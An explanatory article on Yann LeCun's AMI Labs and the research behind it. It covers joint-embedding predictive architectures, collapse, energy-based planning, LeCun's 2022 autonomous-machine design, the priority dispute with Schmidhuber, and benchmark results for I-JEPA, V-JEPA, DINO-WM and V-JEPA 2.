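# AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's company for building world models

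## Language models, world models and learning by prediction

AMI Labs, short for Advanced Machine Intelligence, is a Paris-based research company that Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, where he was chief AI scientist. It drew attention before its launch because LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, was proposing an alternative to the technology behind ChatGPT. Its potential valuation also drew attention. Fortune (2025) reported that by December 2025 LeCun had opened talks that would value the company at about $3.5 billion. The company's website went up in January 2026 and, according to Quartz, opened with the words "Real intelligence does not start in language. It starts in the world."

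AMI Labs wants to build a world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, often as a result of an action. Language models also learn by prediction, and LeCun's disagreement with most of the industry is largely about what a machine should predict.

### Predicting the next word

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that developers train mainly to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Given "The glass fell off the table and", the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, such as 0.5 for "broke", 0.2 for "shattered" and almost 0 for "Tuesday". Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write, the network picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers usually then train the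 model further, with people rating its answers or, for programs and mathematical proofs, a computer checking them.

Language models learn by self-supervised learning, in which the correct answers come from the data. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next token. LeCun has promoted this method for more than a decade, and in 2020 he compared AI to a cake of which self-supervised learning is the bulk, according to TechTalks' *What is next for Yann LeCun after his departure from Meta?* (2025). The method also works on images and video, where a network learns to fill in a hidden part of a picture or the next second of a film.

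LeCun had expected learning by prediction to succeed with video. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation published in the journal *Dædalus*, he says that he worked on predicting video for at least ten years before such training succeeded with text. He hoped that a network able to predict what happens next in a video would also learn that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently. Text turned out to be much easier, and he attributes this to the number of possible outcomes. A vocabulary is finite, so a network can list a probability for every token in it. It can't do the same for every possible video frame because there are too many. Even a frame of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, has 2 to the power of 10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

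### Predicting pixels or predicting an embedding

A network can learn from film of a car driving past trees on a windy day to predict quite well where the car will be half a second later. The leaves will also have moved, but nothing in the film so far determines how. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) uses nearly the same example, in which a driver has to anticipate the other cars but not the position of each leaf.

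A network that predicts pixels must still predict the leaves. A pixel at the edge of a leaf might have an equal chance of being bright sky (1) or dark leaf (0) in the next frame. If training penalises the square of the error, a guess of g has an average penalty of ½g² + ½(1 − g)², which is lowest at g = ½. The network therefore does best by predicting grey, even though the pixel will be either bright or dark. Across thousands of such pixels, this blurs the foliage. LeCun's lecture slides of April 2026, which French Tech Journal (2026) hosts, list this blur as a known fault of pixel prediction and cite a paper he co-wrote in 2016. The leaves also fill more of the frame than the car does, so they can dominate the training error.

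The alternative adds an encoder, a network that turns an input such as an image into a list of numbers called its embedding (or representation). A frame with a million pixels might become a list of a thousand numbers. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what each number represents. A second network, the predictor, uses the embedding of the current frame to predict that of the next. Because the two networks learn together, the encoder can reduce the prediction error by leaving out details the predictor cannot predict. Ideally, the embedding keeps the car's position but omits the movement of the leaves.

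LeCun compares this approach to the gas law taught in schools, PV = nRT, which gives the pressure of a gas from its temperature, volume and amount while ignoring where every molecule is. He calls the design the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA is not a generative model, because it does not produce the data itself, whether words or pixels.

A generative model can avoid blur by picking one possible future at random instead of averaging them all. Current video generators get sharp leaves this way, and LeCun's slides list such methods. His remaining objection is that the generator still has to model foliage in order to draw it. Specialists disagree about whether that effort is wasted, and it will take experiments to find out. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese digest of an English article, quotes Danijar Hafner, who led the Dreamer 4 project at Google DeepMind. Hafner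 doubts that a representation should compress the world so heavily, and points out that Dreamer 4 learns from pixels while making its predictions in an abstract space. Randall Balestriero, who has built JEPA world models with LeCun, says the biggest unknown is how to tell whether the information an encoder keeps is the useful part. He has reason to worry because training rewards an encoder for keeping what is predictable, and some unpredictable things matter a great deal, such as whether the car ahead is about to brake.

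### Collapse

Predicting embeddings allows a shortcut that predicting pixels does not. In frame x of the film, the car is to the left of a tree, and in frame y, half a second later, it is to the right. The model is trained to reduce the distance between the embedding its predictor produces from x and the embedding its encoder produces from y.

A useful encoder might turn x into (2, 7) and y into (9, 7), where the first number happens to follow the car's position. The predictor must then learn how far the car moves in half a second. If it outputs (8, 7), it is off by 1. Now suppose that the encoder ignores its input and turns every image into (0, 0). The predictor only has to output (0, 0), and the error is zero for every pair of frames. This encoder gets a perfect training score even though its output contains no information about the car, the tree or anything else in the images.

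Researchers call this failure collapse. In milder forms, the encoder keeps some information but discards much that it should have kept. A pixel predictor cannot fail in this way because the frame it must match is fixed in advance, whereas a JEPA helps to produce its own target. LeCun describes preventing collapse as the main difficulty of the approach. One family of remedies adds a penalty to the training error. VICReg, a method described in Meta AI's 2022 account, penalizes the encoder when any number in the embedding varies by less than a set amount from one image to another, or when the numbers duplicate one another. An encoder that gives every image the same embedding would therefore score badly.

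### From prediction to planning

To choose what to do, a system needs to predict the results of its possible actions, not only forecast the next frame. In the *Dædalus* conversation, LeCun therefore defines a world model as a function that takes the state of the world at time t and an action the system is considering, and returns the state at time t + 1: s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)). *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version that returns a probability for each possible next state, because the future is uncertain.

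"State" here means a full description of the situation. The system never receives this description directly and must estimate it from observations, such as camera images. In LeCun's approach, the embedding serves as that estimate.

Planning means choosing actions by predicting the results of several candidates and taking the one with the lowest cost. Suppose that a car is 20 metres from a stop line and moving at 10 metres per second, so that its state is (20, 10). The cost is the number of metres between the line and the place where the car stops, with 1,000 added for crossing the line. The planner considers three actions:

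- Holding the speed takes the car over the line after two seconds, at a cost of at least 1,000.
- Braking hard, at 5 metres per second squared, stops it after 10 metres. That is 10 metres short, so the cost is 10.
- Braking gently, at 2.5 metres per second squared, leads through the states (11.25, 7.5), (5, 5) and (1.25, 2.5) to (0, 0), at a cost of 0.

The planner picks gentle braking without having tried any of the three options on the road. In practice it would carry out only the first step, then observe the road again and make a new plan, which control engineers call model-predictive control. Three choices a second over ten seconds already make 59,049 possible sequences. Checking every sequence soon becomes impractical, so real planners search for good ones without listing them all. They also need the model to stay accurate when its own predictions become its inputs. If the model has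 collapsed, so that every situation has the same embedding, every plan appears to reach the goal and the planner can't choose between them.

This arrangement is attractive because it separates the model from the goal. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) contrasts it with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and must largely start again when the task changes. A system with a world model needs a new cost function for a new task, but it keeps its knowledge of how cars brake. LeCun says a pure LLM does no search of this kind, though he acknowledges that some systems built around LLMs generate many candidate answers and use a second network to select the best.

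### From Craik to Ha and Schmidhuber

The idea of a world model is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism carrying a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could use it to try out alternatives before acting. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes SHRDLU, a computer program from the late 1960s that answered questions about toy blocks on a table by consulting a hand-written model of them. Such models did not scale to messier settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, arguing that "the world is its own best model".

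Neural networks offered a way to learn a world model instead of writing it by hand. In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a design with two networks, one that predicts the environment and one that chooses actions. His survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) notes that the predicting network could also be used to plan sequences of actions. Early hardware and training methods kept this line of work small.

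The idea revived when Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, made it work from raw images. In their system, an encoder compressed each frame of a video game, a second network predicted the next compressed frame, and a very small controller picked the actions. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the controller was the first to pass the score that counts as solving a car-racing task. In a second game, based on *Doom*, they trained the controller entirely inside the learned model's predictions, which they called its dream, and it then worked in the actual game with no further training. Here the world model was used for training, whereas LeCun wants the system to consult its world model before each action. Ha and Schmidhuber's encoder also learned by reconstructing the pixels of each frame, a step that JEPA removes.

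### Three meanings of "world model"

Fortune (2026) traces many of today's world-model projects to that 2018 paper, but the projects have since diverged, and researchers now use "world model" to mean at least three different things.

The oldest technical meaning of "world model" is a function, used for control, that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. AMI Labs uses the term this way. Its statement of purpose describes "action-conditioned" models, which take a proposed action as an input so that a system can predict the consequences of its actions and plan accordingly.

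Other developers use the term "world model" for generators of video or interactive scenes. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 produces an environment that a user can walk around in, and World Labs' Marble turns text or pictures into explorable 3D spaces. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) acknowledges that the term is overloaded and distinguishes systems that output images for people to look at from those that output a physically faithful state or an action. An image can look convincing even if the underlying physics is wrong. Chatellier (2026), in *From language models to world models*, argues that plain video generators such as OpenAI's Sora are not world models at all, because a finished clip cannot show what would have happened after a different action.

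Most of the recent research is on generators. Of the 163 systems that Wang and colleagues catalogued, 100 use the two main techniques for generating video and only 5 are JEPAs. They set out to study generators and left out work on representations that take no action as input, so the count understates the interest in JEPA, though generators are probably still more common.

In the remaining sense, a world model is something found inside a network that was built for another purpose. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes that a network contains a world model if some simple function can extract a meaningful description of the world from its internal activity, but could not have extracted it directly from the input. The standard example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned to predict legal moves in the board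 game Othello from lists of moves, without being shown a board. Researchers then trained probes, small programs that predict what is on each square from the network's internal numbers.

The accuracy of a probe depends on how the squares are labeled. In a re-test in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), the simplest kind of probe was correct about 75% of the time when it classified each square as black, white or empty. It was correct almost 99% of the time when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. So the network does keep track of the board, but it represents the pieces by whose turn it is, which suits a player who changes sides every turn.

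Quanta Magazine is more sceptical of such findings and describes what LLMs learn as "bags of heuristics", many separate rules of thumb that do not form one coherent picture. Its main example is a language model that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan but performed much worse when researchers closed 1% of the streets. Li and colleagues would treat that as a different kind of evidence, because it tests the model's behaviour and their definition concerns what is inside the model. They note that a program could perfectly predict the next board in noughts and crosses by looking up each sequence of moves in a table, yet it would be unhelpful to say that the program has a model of the game.

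They also deliberately leave the ability to simulate actions out of their definition, and they note that Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 system would not automatically qualify under it. A network that does qualify would not automatically have a world model in LeCun's sense either. LeCun wants a world model for trying out actions in advance, and finding the Othello board inside a network does not establish that the network tries out moves on that board before choosing one.

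## LeCun's 2022 design for an autonomous machine

LeCun made his name with convolutional neural networks, which recognise images by passing the same small filters over every part of a picture, so a filter that detects an edge in one corner also works in the others. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In 2013, as The Decoder recounts, Mark Zuckerberg hired him at Facebook, now Meta, where he founded the Fundamental AI Research (FAIR) laboratory. He is also a professor at New York University, a post that LeCun and Manyika list alongside his role at AMI Labs.

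In June 2022, LeCun posted a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), on OpenReview, a website where researchers comment publicly on each other's work. In it, he asked how a machine could learn as efficiently as a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours. He proposed that it learn how the world works mostly by watching, then use that knowledge to plan. He had been giving talks on these ideas for seven or eight years. Asked in ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun* why he had written them down now, LeCun, then 62, replied that "we see time running out".

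### One decision, module by module

The design has six modules: a configurator, perception, a world model, a cost module, an actor and a short-term memory. All are meant to be differentiable, which means the machine can calculate how a small change in a module's input would change its output. A warehouse robot that has to fetch a box from the far end of an aisle would make one decision as follows.

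1. The configurator sets up the other modules for the task. It directs perception towards the box and any obstacles, and it tells the cost module to charge for distance from the box.
2. Perception turns the camera images into an estimate of the current state, s[0].
3. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, such as driving straight ahead for five seconds.
4. The world model predicts the state after each action, using every prediction as the starting point for the next.
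5. The cost module gives each predicted state a number and adds the numbers up. In this plan the robot passes within a centimetre of a shelf, which costs 50, and the distance still to cover costs 6. The total is 56.
6. The actor improves the plan. Because the modules are differentiable, it can calculate that steering slightly to the left would lower the total, and how steeply. After a few rounds the robot's predicted path clears the shelf, at a cost of 1 for closeness and 7 for distance, or 8 in all.
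7. The robot carries out the first action only. The short-term memory, which has kept track of the states and their costs, stores them for later training, and the cycle starts again.

This loop is the model-predictive control of the 1950s and 1960s, except that the machine learns its world model and part of its cost function, and LeCun does not present it as new. In reinforcement learning the reward usually comes from the environment, but this machine contains the formula for the cost, so the robot can tell that a path is bad without scraping the shelf.

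Planning is slow and occupies the machine's only world model, so LeCun adds a faster mode, in which a policy network chooses an action directly from the state. The network is trained on plans from the slow mode, so a robot that has planned its way past the shelf many times would eventually pass it without planning. He calls the fast mode Mode-1 and the slow one Mode-2, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's System 1 and System 2. He also speculates that people have a single configurable world model too, which would explain why they can consciously plan only one thing at a time.

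### The fixed cost and the trained critic

The cost of a state s has two parts: C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s). The designers specify the first part, the intrinsic cost, and training does not change it. For a robot, it might include terms for excessive force, dangerous heat and a low battery. LeCun would also allow social terms, such as one that raises the cost when humans are in pain.

The second part, the critic, is a network that learns to predict future intrinsic cost. Suppose the warehouse robot is far from its charger with 15% of its battery left. Its intrinsic cost is only 1, but ten minutes later the battery is nearly flat and the cost is 40. The short-term memory records both states and their costs. Training then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its output for the earlier state and the later cost of 40. After that, the critic predicts a high cost for a five-second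 plan that ends far from the charger with a low battery, even though nothing goes wrong within the five seconds. The configurator can also configure the critic for a temporary subgoal, such as reaching the box.

LeCun says the intrinsic cost must be immutable, to stop the machine from drifting towards bad behaviour. But his equations define it as a weighted sum of separate drives, u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) and so on, and let the configurator set the weights. If the configurator set the weight on human pain to zero, it would switch that drive off without changing the drive's formula. LeCun advises against any more complex adjustment of the intrinsic cost, because it could make the basic drives, including safety guardrails, hard to control. But changing the weights is enough to cause the problem, which matters for any claim that the design is safe by construction.

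### JEPA in symbols

LeCun expected building world models to be the main obstacle to progress in AI for decades, and JEPA is his proposal for how to do it. He had come to this approach recently. He told ZDNET that he had favoured generative models for video until about 2020 and gave them up because attempts to train image models by reconstruction had been "a complete failure".

Let x be a stretch of video and y the stretch that follows. Two encoders, which need not be identical, produce the embeddings s_x and s_y. The predictor receives s_x and a latent variable z, an extra input that stands for whatever x does not reveal about y. The energy is the prediction error,

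E(x, y, z) = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z)),

where D is a measure of distance, such as the squared difference. Nobody supplies z. When the model compares x with a given y, it tries the possible values of z and keeps the one that fits best, so that the energy of the pair is F(x, y) = min over z of E(x, y, z). A low energy means that y is a plausible continuation of x. (LeCun also uses "energy" for the cost of a state, which is a different quantity.)

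His example is a car approaching a fork in the road. Suppose the embedding is a single number, the car's distance in metres to the right of the fork's centre line, and half of all cars end up at −10 and half at +10. A predictor without a latent variable minimizes squared error by predicting 0, which is in the field between the two roads. The same averaging produces the grey pixel in blurry video prediction, so moving from pixels to embeddings doesn't prevent it by itself.

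Now let z be either 0 or 1. The predictor can learn to output −10 when z is 0 and +10 when z is 1. If the car ends up at +9, the two energies are 361 and 1, so F is 1. A car in the middle of the field, at 0, has an energy of 100 for either value of z. The model therefore assigns low energy to both roads and high energy to the middle of the field.

It has done so without assigning any probabilities. LeCun considers this an advantage for video, where the number of possible frames is vast. However, the energies do not show whether left turns are common or rare, and a planner needs that information if the left-hand road is dangerous. For planning, LeCun reintroduces probability by having the machine draw values of z from a distribution.

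A JEPA's encoder might leave out some unpredictable details, such as the movement of leaves, so the model needs the latent variable only for those the encoder keeps. In LeCun's design, training determines what the encoder keeps, but he suggests influencing this by adding outputs that must predict quantities known to matter, such as the distance to the car ahead. That would help with the worry that an encoder may keep the wrong information, although somebody has to choose the quantities.

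### Why limit the latent variable?

If z could be any number, the predictor could ignore x and output z. For the car in the field, z = 0 would give an energy of zero. Every continuation would then have zero energy, even with encoders that work well. LeCun treats this as another form of collapse and proposes limiting how much information z can carry. With two possible values of z, at most two embeddings can have zero energy for a given x. The designer could also give z very few dimensions, push most of its components to zero or add noise to it.

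The established alternative was contrastive training, which lowers the energy of true pairs and raises the energy of mismatched ones, such as the approaching car followed by a car in a field. LeCun objects that this raises the energy only where someone has supplied a wrong example. If each number in an embedding is divided into ten intervals, covering every combination of just ten numbers takes ten billion examples, and real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more. Limiting z while keeping the embeddings informative shrinks the low-energy region in every direction at once, without any wrong examples.

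Training a JEPA in this way has four aims: s_x should contain as much information as possible about x, s_y should contain as much as possible about y, s_y should be easy to predict from s_x, and z should contribute as little as possible to the prediction.

LeCun acknowledges that his argument against contrastive training concerns the worst case. In practice, such methods were popular and successful for images, and his own group had helped to revive them in the 2000s. The alternative also had a weakness, because there is no simple way to maximise information directly. VICReg, the method he recommends, guards against duplicate numbers by making the numbers uncorrelated, but uncorrelated numbers can still carry the same information. For example, a number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 is uncorrelated with its own square, although it determines the square completely.

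### Planning a journey

Planning an hour's commute as muscle movements, one per millisecond, would take 3.6 million steps, more than any planner could search through. People plan such a trip in large steps and fill in the details as they go. LeCun proposes stacking JEPAs so that a machine can do the same. The lower one keeps a lot of detail and predicts the next few seconds. The upper one takes the lower one's embeddings as input, discards more detail and predicts further ahead. Similarly, a driver can predict roughly when the car will reach the station without knowing which traffic lights will be red in ten minutes.

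Suppose the goal is to be at the office by nine. The upper level searches for a sequence of abstract actions with a low predicted cost, and arrives at "be at the station by 8:15" and "be on the 8:20 train". These are conditions that a body can't carry out directly, so each becomes the cost function of the level below, which searches for finer steps that satisfy it: leave the house, start the car, drive. Leaving the house then becomes the cost function for standing up and walking to the door, and so on down to the muscles. The lowest levels can settle their plans only at the moment of acting, when the machine detects what is in the way.

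Working strictly from the top down can fail because the upper level may set a condition that the lower level cannot meet, such as crossing town in two minutes. LeCun says it would be better to optimise all the levels together. He also wants the machine to learn its abstract actions, whereas in most earlier methods engineers defined them. He cites one exception, Director, a 2022 system by Danijar Hafner and colleagues that learned a hierarchical world model through reinforcement learning.

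The paper contains no experiment with the full design, and LeCun acknowledges that he could not specify much of it. His first open question is whether anyone can train a hierarchical JEPA from video. He calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part because he has no method for training it to break a complex task into subgoals. The workings of the short-term memory are vague. The actor's search is also uncertain, because the calculation that steered the robot away from the shelf works only if the cost rises gradually. If the cost jumps on contact, or if the choice is between left and right, the machine needs another kind of search. A few gaps had closed since Meta AI previewed the design in February 2022. The preview listed the training of the critic among the unsettled parts, but by June LeCun had at least the simple method described above.

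He compared the paper to saying that people need a rocket, not a taller ladder, to get to the moon, and added, "I can't give you the details of how we build rockets". In the same interview, he acknowledged that his team might meet obstacles it couldn't overcome in using JEPA to train a world model.

### Schmidhuber's claim to the main ideas

LeCun wrote at the start of the paper that others had already formulated almost all of its ideas, but he later listed what he considered its main original contributions, including the hierarchical JEPA and its use in planning. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose 1990 two-network design had also paired a world model with a controller, objected within weeks. He published a critique titled "LeCun's 2022 paper rehashes but does not cite essential work of 1990-2015" and told ZDNET that several of his own papers contained most of the listed contributions.

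In *The Eighty-Year Argument*, DeSegur quotes LeCun's answer on OpenReview. LeCun declined to enter "a sterile dispute" and traced differentiable world models to optimal control. He added that Michael Jordan, Bernard Widrow, Paul Werbos and others had used neural networks to learn world models in the late 1980s, before Schmidhuber did. Elsewhere he accused Schmidhuber of "flag-planting", meaning that he wrote down ideas without getting them to work. Schmidhuber replied that the inventor of a method should get credit for inventing it, and whoever popularizes it should get credit for popularizing it.

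In March 2026 Schmidhuber made a narrower claim that is harder to dismiss. He wrote that JEPA is "essentially identical" to Predictability Maximization, or PMAX, a method he had developed in 1992 with his student Daniel Prelinger. Lifeboat Foundation's *The 2022 JEPA is essentially the 1992 PMAX* reproduces his explanation. One network encodes an input, and a second network, given a different but related input, learns to predict that code from its own. The first network learns to make its code more predictable without losing too much information about its input. In the simplest version, it must still reconstruct the input, which prevents collapse. Another version maximises the variance of the code, an idea similar to VICReg's.

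This covers most of what LeCun asks of a JEPA. Schmidhuber's description has no counterpart to the latent variable z, and he relies on his other papers for planning and hierarchy. But LeCun's survey of related work credits a 1992 method by Suzanna Becker and Geoffrey Hinton as the first joint-embedding design trained without contrastive examples. According to Schmidhuber, PMAX outperformed that method on a stereo vision task, so PMAX belonged in the same paragraph of the survey.

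LeCun joked in reply that he had invented everything, because he had written f(x) = 0 in high school and every theory is a special case of it. In April 2026, after a complaint about his lecture at Brown University, he wrote, "I did not 'invent' world models, and neither did Juergen." That is true of world models in general, but it doesn't address PMAX. DeSegur thinks both men are partly right, and notes that the first large JEPA for images used roughly 10,000 times as much computing as the 1992 experiments. Schmidhuber seems to have the better case on citation. Neither the 1992 experiments nor the 2022 paper showed that the idea could produce a machine that plans.

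### From "autonomous" to "advanced"

The initials AMI already appear in the title of the 2022 paper, where the A stood for "autonomous". By March 2024 it stood for "advanced" in slides by LeCun (2024) for a talk at Harvard, which set out "Desiderata for AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence)". At a conference in Paris in February 2025, LeCun said that Meta's researchers used AMI in place of AGI, artificial general intelligence, and pronounced it "ami", the French word for friend. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes his remarks.

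LeCun objects to the word "general" in AGI. "Humans are highly specialized," he said in a talk reported by Columbia Engineering, and they don't notice because some problems are beyond what they can imagine. He later co-wrote a paper that proposes "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" as a replacement for AGI. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* summarises the paper's central argument that evolution specialised human intelligence and left people unable to see their own blind spots.

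The change of name has not made his goals less ambitious. In the Harvard slides, he calls for assistants with "(super-)human-level intelligence", which is close to what many people mean by AGI.

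## The first JEPA models, 2023 to mid-2025

In the three years after LeCun's 2022 paper, he and colleagues at FAIR and New York University built some parts of the system it described, starting with the encoder and later adding planning. By June 2025 they had a model that could guide a robot arm to pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere, in a laboratory absent from its training data. People still had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps.

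### Filling in parts of a picture

The first JEPA model, I-JEPA (the I stands for "image"), learned from still images. Mahmoud Assran and colleagues introduced it in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023). The model divides each image into a grid of 14 by 14 or 16 by 16 patches.

1. The target encoder processes the whole image and produces an embedding for every patch.
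2. The program picks four rectangular blocks at random, each covering 15 to 20% of the image. The embeddings of the patches in these blocks are the targets.
3. It picks a larger block, covering at least 85% of the image, and removes everything that overlaps with the targets. On average, about a quarter of the image's patches remain.
4. The context encoder processes only these remaining patches.
5. The predictor takes the context encoder's output and the position of a target block, and predicts the embeddings of the patches in that block. Training adjusts the context encoder and the predictor to reduce the squared error.

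The encoder learns for itself what to keep, but the results depend heavily on how researchers hide part of the input, which they call masking. To test an encoder, they froze it (stopped adjusting its numbers) and trained a simple classifier on its embeddings. With labels for only 1% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, a small I-JEPA reached an accuracy of 54.2%. Hiding scattered patches instead of blocks cut this to 17.6%, probably because a network can guess a single patch from its neighbours without recognising anything. With one target block instead of four, accuracy was 9.0%.

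The same paper has the most favourable evidence for LeCun's argument against predicting pixels. A larger I-JEPA scored 66.9% on the 1% test, while a version that predicted pixels scored 40.7%, despite training for longer. The researchers also trained a separate network to turn I-JEPA's predictions into pictures. These showed the back of a bird or the top of a car in the right pose, but the background and fine details varied between pictures. This suggests that the embeddings contained information about the object and left out much of the rest, as LeCun had hoped.

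I-JEPA's gains were smaller over the best-known pixel method, the Masked Autoencoder (MAE). With a frozen encoder and all the ImageNet labels, I-JEPA was right 79.3% of the time and MAE 77.2%. I-JEPA needed less than a tenth of the computing. MAE was better at counting objects, and it was also slightly more accurate, at 87.8% to 87.1%, when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on the labels. I-JEPA's main advantages were therefore that it needed less computing to train and that its embeddings were useful without further adjustment.

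### Why the encoder doesn't usually collapse

LeCun had recommended preventing collapse with a penalty such as VICReg's, but I-JEPA uses a different remedy, which an earlier image method called BYOL had made popular. Training never adjusts the target encoder to reduce the error. Instead, after every step, each number θ′ in the target encoder moves slightly towards the corresponding number θ in the context encoder:

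θ′ ← 0.996 θ′ + 0.004 θ.

If θ jumped from 0 to 1 and stayed there, θ′ would be 0.004 after one step and would take about 173 steps to reach 0.5. The target encoder's weights are thus a moving average of the context encoder's recent weights. I-JEPA gradually raises the 0.996 to 1, so the target encoder stops changing by the end of training.

*Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (Bardes, Garrido and colleagues, 2024) adapts an explanation, first offered for BYOL, of why this should help. Suppose the target embedding is a single number, which is 2 for half of the training clips and 8 for the other half. If the context encoder discards whatever distinguishes the two kinds of clip, even the best predictor will be off by 3 on average. If the encoder keeps the distinction, the error can fall to zero. Making the two targets equal would also remove the error,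 but the training step doesn't change the targets, so the error can be reduced only if the context encoder carries more information.

This reasoning assumes that the predictor is always close to the best one possible. Bardes and colleagues hypothesize that the slow average ensures this by giving the predictor time to catch up. Their derivation also ignores the position of the hidden region. Collapse remains possible in principle. If both encoders ever gave every input the same embedding, the error would be zero, and the moving average would keep them there. In practice the method worked, and *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) still treats the asymmetry between the two encoders as central to preventing collapse. LeWorldModel, a 2026 model, uses a penalty on the embeddings instead of this asymmetry, as Lanji, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *UniJEPA*.

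### From images to video

Bardes and colleagues applied the same recipe to video. They trained V-JEPA on about 2 million public videos, using 16-frame clips about three seconds long. The hidden blocks cover about 90% of each clip on average. They stay in the same place throughout the clip because, if a block were hidden in only one frame, the network could find nearly the same content in the next frame.

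V-JEPA was good at recognising movement. On Something-Something v2, a set of clips whose labels depend on the movement and not the objects, a classifier on its frozen embeddings was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 50.6% for DINOv2, an image encoder that Meta had also trained without labels. With only 5% of the labels, V-JEPA scored 54.0% and the best of three rival video models scored 42.9%. DINOv2 did better on photographs, scoring 86.2% on ImageNet to V-JEPA's 77.4%. Bardes and colleagues suspected that this was because the available video collections were less varied than the image collections.

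The V-JEPA team also compared predicting embeddings with predicting pixels in a cleaner test than most, using the same network, videos and number of training steps for both and tuning each separately. Predicting embeddings scored 73.7% against 68.6% for pixels on Kinetics-400, a set of human actions that are often recognisable from the objects in view, and 74.8% against 73.3% on ImageNet. These gains were much smaller than I-JEPA's 26 points. The gap almost disappeared on Something-Something v2, at 66.2% against 66.0%, although that dataset tests the recognition of movement, which matters most to a planner. The evidence for faster training was more convincing, as V-JEPA took roughly half the training time of large pixel-predicting models.

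V-JEPA learned from video by filling in regions hidden throughout the clip, not by forecasting later frames. When the researchers let the encoder see only parts of the first 12 frames, so that the model had to predict what came later, accuracy on movement fell from 67.4% to 63.6%. With the first 6 frames, it fell to 49.8%. The best encoder therefore came from a different task than the forecasting a planner has to do.

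V-JEPA also lacked the latent variable that LeCun's 2022 design uses for uncertainty. Its predictor receives an extra input that the paper calls z, but this is the known position of the hidden region. The predictor makes only one prediction, even when several outcomes are possible. In LeCun's example of a car approaching a fork, V-JEPA's training error is equally low for any prediction between the two roads. I-JEPA has the same limitation, and its squared error is lowest for a prediction exactly midway between the roads.

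### Planning with a borrowed encoder

I-JEPA and V-JEPA could not plan because neither took actions as input. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) added them. It used DINOv2 as a frozen encoder and trained only a predictor, which takes the embeddings of up to three recent frames and the actions taken, and predicts the embedding of a later frame. A frozen encoder cannot collapse, so DINO-WM did not need a moving average. The encoder also cannot adapt to the predictor, so DINO-WM tests planning in embedding space without testing how a JEPA learns its embeddings.

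The tests took place in six simulated settings. The goal was always a picture of the desired result, and the planner looked for actions whose predicted embedding came closest to the embedding of that picture. On four of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues measured success over 50 attempts:

| Task | DINO-WM | DreamerV3 | IRIS | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a ball through a maze | 98% | 100% | 74% | 0% |
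| Go through a door to another room | 96% | 100% | 4% | 0% |
| Match the pose of a jointed arm | 92% | 64% | 18% | 0% |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 90% | 30% | 32% | 0% |

DINO-WM also came closest to the goal in the remaining settings, which involved a rope and a pile of particles. But the comparison put the other three models at a disadvantage, because they normally learn with the help of rewards. Zhou and colleagues withheld rewards because they wanted a model that was not tied to one task, and they blame the missing rewards for TD-MPC2's zeros. They also stress that DINO-WM plans without expert demonstrations, but its training data for the block-pushing task came from replaying such demonstrations with added noise.

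DINO-WM also reports more informative tests, which changed one part of the model at a time. With a single embedding for the whole image instead of one for each patch, success at pushing the block fell from 90% to 44%. The planner evidently needs to know where objects are, and an encoder can discard that information while still recognising what they are. Training the predictor to reconstruct pixels as well reduced success from 92% to 80%, which supports LeCun's view that reconstructing the image is a distraction.

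Another result counts against LeCun's 2022 method of improving a plan, which calculates how a small change in each action would alter the plan's score. Zhou and colleagues compared it with the cross-entropy method, which tries random actions and then tries more like the best ones. When each method planned once and carried out the whole plan, the cross-entropy method succeeded in 86% of block-pushing attempts and LeCun's method in 28%.

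The model succeeded 82% of the time when walls and doors were in unfamiliar places, but only 34% of the time when blocks had unfamiliar shapes. A single round of planning took 53 seconds.

### V-JEPA 2 and 62 hours of robot video

In June 2025, *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) combined the work on video and on planning. The researchers trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images, using V-JEPA's masking and a slower moving average. The largest encoder had a billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. It averaged 88.2% accuracy on six recognition tests, 4 points higher than a smaller model trained in the old way. Using eleven times as many videos and images accounted for 1 point of the gain, and the larger encoder for 1.5.

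Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2's predictions on videos of people cooking. The model had to name the action that would begin one second later. The right action was among its five best guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over the types of action, compared with 27.6% for the previous best system. But most of this accuracy came from the encoder's description of the present, and adding the predictor's forecast helped only slightly, so the test mainly shows how well V-JEPA 2 recognises what is already happening.

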